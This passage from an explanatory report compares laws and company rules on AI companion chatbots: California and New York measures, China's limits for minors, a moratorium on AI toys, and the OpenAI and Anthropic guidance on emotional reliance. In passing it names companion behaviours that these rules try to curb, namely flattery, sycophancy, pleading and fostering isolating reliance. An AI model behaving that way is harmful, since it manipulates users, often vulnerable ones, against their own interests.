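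Some newer laws regulate more than particular behaviours. Levy reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports a five-year moratorium on sales of AI-enabled children's toys, during which a task force will study their effect on development. MultiState calls the moratorium enacted, but this may mean only that the legislature had passed it, because the same update covers the companion bill for minors, which the governor did not sign until months later.

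### What companies tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec. In a section on real-world ties, added in October 2025, OpenAI tells the model to support users' connections with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. In a separate section, OpenAI tells the model not to be sycophantic.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support. It tells Claude not to flatter users or try to make them reliant on it, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Someone who has said she wants to make friends, however, probably would not endorse spending every evening with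 a chatbot.

These rules apply to adults as well as minors and cover more situations than most of the laws. But a model may not follow them reliably even after training, and the companies can change them at any time. A separate companion app built on the same model can also give the model a different personality. The rules concern what the model writes, so they can limit flattery and pleading but can't control when the app is available or when it sends notifications.

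### Do any of these rules limit contingency?

None of the four laws in the table sets a minimum delay or allows a companion to answer only some messages. China's time limits for minors reduce availability, and a moratorium on AI toys would eliminate it for toys that families haven't already bought. New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions will slightly raise the necessity index for minors, which makes a companion more contingent.

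Laws on how companions respond to particular user acts mostly require them to respond more reliably. In California and New York, a companion must refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services. In China, if a user's life appears to be in danger, the company must also contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services there must stop whenever a user asks to leave.
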